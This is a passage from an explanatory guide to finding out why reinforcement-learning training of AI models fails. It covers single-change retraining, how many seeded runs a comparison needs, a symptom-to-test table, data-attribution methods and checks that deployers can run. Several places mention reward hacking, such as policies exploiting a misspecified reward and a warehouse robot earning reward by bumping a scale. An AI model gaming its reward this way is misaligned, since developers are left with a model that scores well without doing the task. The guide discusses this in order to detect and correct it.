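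Success on a small task rules out less. The rounding errors that caused some training runs to collapse grow with answer length, so a short puzzle might not reveal them. Qi and colleagues' test was closer to real training because it used ordinary mathematics questions that their model could already sometimes solve.

### Change one thing and retrain

Developers should wait until this point to swap the data, the reward or the learner, as in the warehouse example's four training runs. The starting model, the number of updates and the final test should stay the same. To separate the effect of the rollouts from that of the learner, developers can train each learner on each set of rollouts, as Mao and colleagues did with two OLMo checkpoints.

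Each run should start from the original model rather than the one that failed. A policy that has learned to exploit its reward may rarely try anything else, so it might not recover even with a corrected reward. The developers would then wrongly conclude that the original reward was fine. The robots that needed a new network to learn from their old data had a similar problem.

A difference between two runs may also be due to chance, so the last test is to repeat them with new seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls this the control condition for the whole comparison. Anyone who trains once with each recipe and attributes the difference to the recipe assumes that the same recipe would get the same score twice. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

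### How many runs a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs for such comparisons. The standard approximation is

n ≈ 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²,

where n is the number of runs per arm (that is, per version), Δ is the true difference that the developers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The two z values depend on how much risk of error they accept. At the usual 5% level, z_α is 1.96, and the test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. At 80% power, z_β is 0.84, and the test detects a real difference of size Δ four times out of five.

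Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, and the developers want to detect a 2-point difference in mean score between the old and corrected data. Then n ≈ 2 × 4 × 7.84 / 4 = 15.7, so they need 16 runs on each dataset, or 32 in total.

An interaction, such as the 23-point one in the warehouse example, takes more runs to measure because it combines four averages instead of two. Each average adds random error, so the variance of the result is 4σ²/n instead of 2σ²/n. A 2-point interaction therefore needs 32 runs for each of the four combinations, or 128 in total. A 1-point interaction needs about 500 in total.

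| Standard deviation between seeds | Total runs to detect a 2-point difference | Total runs to detect a 2-point interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 32 |
| 2 points | 32 | 128 |
| 5 points | 198 | 788 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low because the formula assumes that the developers know σ. Colas and colleagues also warn that the error rates become inaccurate when the scores don't meet the assumptions of the statistical test.

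The spread varies a lot between projects. Verma uses 5 points for his own runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points for coding models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1 for those with 7 billion. Each figure comes from only three seeds, which is too few for a reliable estimate. If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the true standard deviation could be as high as 3 points.

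Using the same seeds for both versions may reduce the number of runs needed. *The Illusion of Diversity* did this with GRPO and a modified algorithm, and the smaller model gained 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points from the modification with three seeds. The standard deviation of these gains is 0.17, whereas with unrelated seeds we would expect about 0.76, based on how much each algorithm's scores vary. Pairing won't always help this much, because two policies that have diverged produce different rollouts even with the same seed.

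The developers should also decide beforehand which measure counts. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, which algorithm did better on the first attempt depended on the seed. But when each model had 256 attempts per problem, the modified algorithm scored 2.3 to 4.4 points higher with all three seeds.

### From symptoms to tests

A developer usually starts with a symptom on a chart or a complaint from a user. The table lists likely causes in training and in the data, and the test that best tells them apart.

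| Symptom | Possible training fault | Possible data fault | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, true success falls | The reward favours the wrong behaviour | Wrong answer keys or incomplete unit tests | Read high-reward rollouts, then correct the annotations they exploit and see whether they still earn reward |
| Reward stays at zero | The verifier can't read correct answers, the reward is too rare, or the update is broken | Impossible tasks, tasks too hard for this model, or wrong keys | Submit a known solution, then measure the starting model's success |
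| Sudden collapse | Unstable updates, or a mismatch between the generating and training programs | A batch of corrupted or unusual tasks | Resume from before the collapse, once with other tasks and once with a changed learner |
| Failure in one group of tasks | The verifier mishandles that group's answer format | Wrong keys or too few examples in that group | Audit the group and test the verifier on its answers |
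| Failure only after release | The learner favoured a wrong goal that worked in training | Training tasks unlike users' requests | Replay the failed requests on the saved model outside the serving software, then retrain with similar tasks |

If the reward is stuck at zero, for example, the developers first run the verifier on a known solution. If the verifier rejects it, they compare the solution with the stored annotation to see which is wrong. If the verifier accepts it, they have the starting model attempt the task many times. If the model never succeeds, the task is too hard for it or the task's instructions leave something out. If the model sometimes succeeds but its reward in training is always zero, the most likely cause is the training software.

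Developers also need to wait before they call a flat curve a failure, because the reward can lag behind the model's ability. In Verma's runs the lag was about 50 to 100 steps, though he warns it may differ in other projects.

### Six causes other than the algorithm

In a book published in July 2026, Verma argues that the learning algorithm is rarely the reason a run fails. He attributes most failures to six other causes and recommends checking them all before changing the algorithm. The last column below applies the working definition to his list.

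| Cause | Typical sign | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The starting model solves almost none or almost all of the tasks | Data |
| Reward | The reward rises while success on the task falls | Training |
| Evaluation or reporting | The result changes with the test settings, or the gain is smaller than the variation between seeds | Neither |
| Connections between programs | The reward stays flat without any error message | Training |
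| Infrastructure | A healthy run stops after hours, for instance because a disk is full | Neither |
| Settings | The run crashes at once | Training |

Ruling out the algorithm doesn't rule out a training failure. Three of the six causes are training faults, and Verma thinks people suspect one of them, the reward, too rarely. The signs are only a first guide. For example, a rising reward with falling success can come from wrong answer keys, which would be a data failure.

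This is one practitioner's experience, mostly with runs on one or a few GPUs, and he presents it as a pattern he noticed, not a count of failures by cause. Some of his own cases don't fit the pattern well. When he first trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps and its answers became identical. He blames the clipping rule, and the collapse stopped after he changed it and added a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. He made both changes together, so the run doesn't show which one helped, but both altered the update rule.

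That repair exposed other faults in later versions of the run, which had too few training tasks and problems with answer length and the learning rate. The final version was stable, but the tasks were too hard for the model. A team that had stopped after the first repair could have concluded that the algorithm was not at fault.

Controlled research has also found failures caused by the algorithm. BCQ succeeded on logs where a standard algorithm failed, and periodic resets helped agents that had stopped learning from good data. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, changing only the algorithm added about 2 points for both model sizes and with every seed, though the original method already worked.

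The two kinds of evidence come from different situations. If a new project fails while using a well-tested algorithm, the mistake is probably somewhere else. The algorithm is more likely to be at fault when it is new, when it has to learn from a fixed log, or when the network has an unusual design. Verma himself recommends a different update rule for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

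### Tracing a failure to individual records

Retraining with one thing changed can show that the data are at fault, but not which records are responsible. Data attribution methods are meant to estimate how much each training record contributed to a model's behaviour without retraining the model for each one.

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a version for online reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization. Each record is a single step, with a situation, an action, a reward and the learner's estimate of the action's advantage. The method calculates how a record would change the network and which change would raise expected reward. The record's score is the dot product of these two changes, which is positive when they point in similar directions.

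Suppose a network has only two adjustable numbers, and the direction that raises reward is (1, 2). A record that pushes the network by (0.3, −0.1) scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, so it helps slightly. A record that pushes it by (0.3, −0.4) scores 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so it does harm.

In every environment the researchers examined, the most harmful records had inaccurate advantage estimates. On the frozen-lake task, they checked the estimates by continuing the game from the same situations many times. For many harmful records, the estimate had the wrong sign, so the learner was reinforcing bad actions or discouraging good ones.

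This result complicates the use of attribution to find bad data, because the records accurately described the agent's observations, actions and rewards. The learner had added the wrong number itself, so under the working definition these were training faults that appeared in the data.

Hu and colleagues then removed harmful records before each update. Agents matched the performance of ordinary training in 20–67% fewer rounds, depending on the task. Removing records at random made the results worse, so the scores contained useful information. Removing every record with a negative score was often not the best choice, because the combined effect of several records isn't simply the sum of their individual effects.

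The scores cover only one round, in which the policy collects a batch and learns from it. Over many rounds, attribution becomes much harder because each record also affects which data the policy collects next. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores therefore don't show what would have happened without a record. In the warehouse robot's log, thousands of records each contribute slightly to the robot's habit of bumping the scale. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, and none of them is the original cause.

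*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate a record's influence, defined as the change in the final policy's performance if the developers removed the record and replayed the rest of the training. Removing a record changes both the network that later updates build on and the policy that collects later data.

In a simulated spacecraft landing, some records that looked harmful within their own round turned out to help several rounds later. Liu and colleagues tested their estimates by removing groups of records, retraining two simulated robots and comparing the actual effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, where 1 would be perfect. For a simpler method that ignores later rounds, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.14.

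Including the effect on later data hardly changed these results, which suggests that this effect may matter less than expected. But the test covered only two rounds, and the researchers warn that the effect could be larger in other settings. In the warehouse example, the fault takes many rounds to spread.

With correlations this low, a score can justify inspecting a record but isn't enough to show that the record caused the failure. Attribution to expected reward also can't reveal a misspecified reward. If the robot earns reward by bumping the scale, a record that trains it to do so will count as helpful. The method is more useful for choosing which tasks to audit by hand. Developers can then correct the faulty tasks and retrain.

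### Models that developers train only once

No company will train its largest model 32 times to detect a 2-point difference. With one run per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the difference has to exceed about 5.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. The developers also have to estimate the standard deviation from other runs, usually of smaller models.

Large effects are easier to establish than small ones. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, trained each version only once, so small differences between the versions could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the failure it describes, which occurred in 100% of cases in every version, and again on 200 new cases.

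More test questions can't replace more training runs. With 10,000 questions, developers can measure very precisely how often one model fails, but they still don't know how often another model trained with the same recipe would fail. The measurement is enough to decide whether to release the model, but not to blame the recipe's data for a small decline.

Developers can run the swaps on smaller models instead, with several seeds each. This works well for broken verifiers and wrong answer keys, which don't depend on the size of the model. It is less reliable for reward hacking, because a large model may find an exploit that small ones never try. Developers can also save copies of the large model during training and repeat only the last stage from one of them. That can reveal a fault in the last stage, but the copy will still have any faults from earlier stages.

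Much of the evidence can be gathered without retraining. If the verifier rejects a correct answer, it is faulty. Another run is needed only to show that this fault caused the failure.

### What deployers can test

A company that uses someone else's model can't change the data or reward used to train it, but it can find out whether the fault is in the model or in its own system. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend recording every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, and retesting whatever the change affects. The company needs a fixed set of test requests for this, and should run them several times because the model's answers vary.

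When an answer is wrong, the company can replace one part of the system at a time:

1. Give the model the correct document directly instead of letting it search. If the answer is now right, the search was at fault.
2. Replace a tool's output with a result that someone has checked by hand.
3. Remove the standing instructions, or restore last month's version.
4. Send the same request to the same model on another company's servers, a comparison that could have helped to locate two of Anthropic's three serving bugs.

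Complaints should be measured as a rate, but Pan, Hong and Xie say that reports of AI incidents often omit the denominator. If a company receives 40 complaints about 20,000 requests in one month and 60 about 60,000 in the next, the number of complaints has risen but the rate has halved, from 0.2% to 0.1%.

Mukherji and colleagues suggest that anyone buying a training environment should ask the supplier to show what score an agent gets for doing nothing, what score a cheating agent gets, and whether an honest agent still succeeds after the latest change.

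If the failure persists with correct documents, working tools and a different host, it probably comes from the model. The company still can't tell whether the model's training or its data was at fault, but it can send the developer the exact requests, settings, model version and failure rate so that the developer can reproduce the failure.
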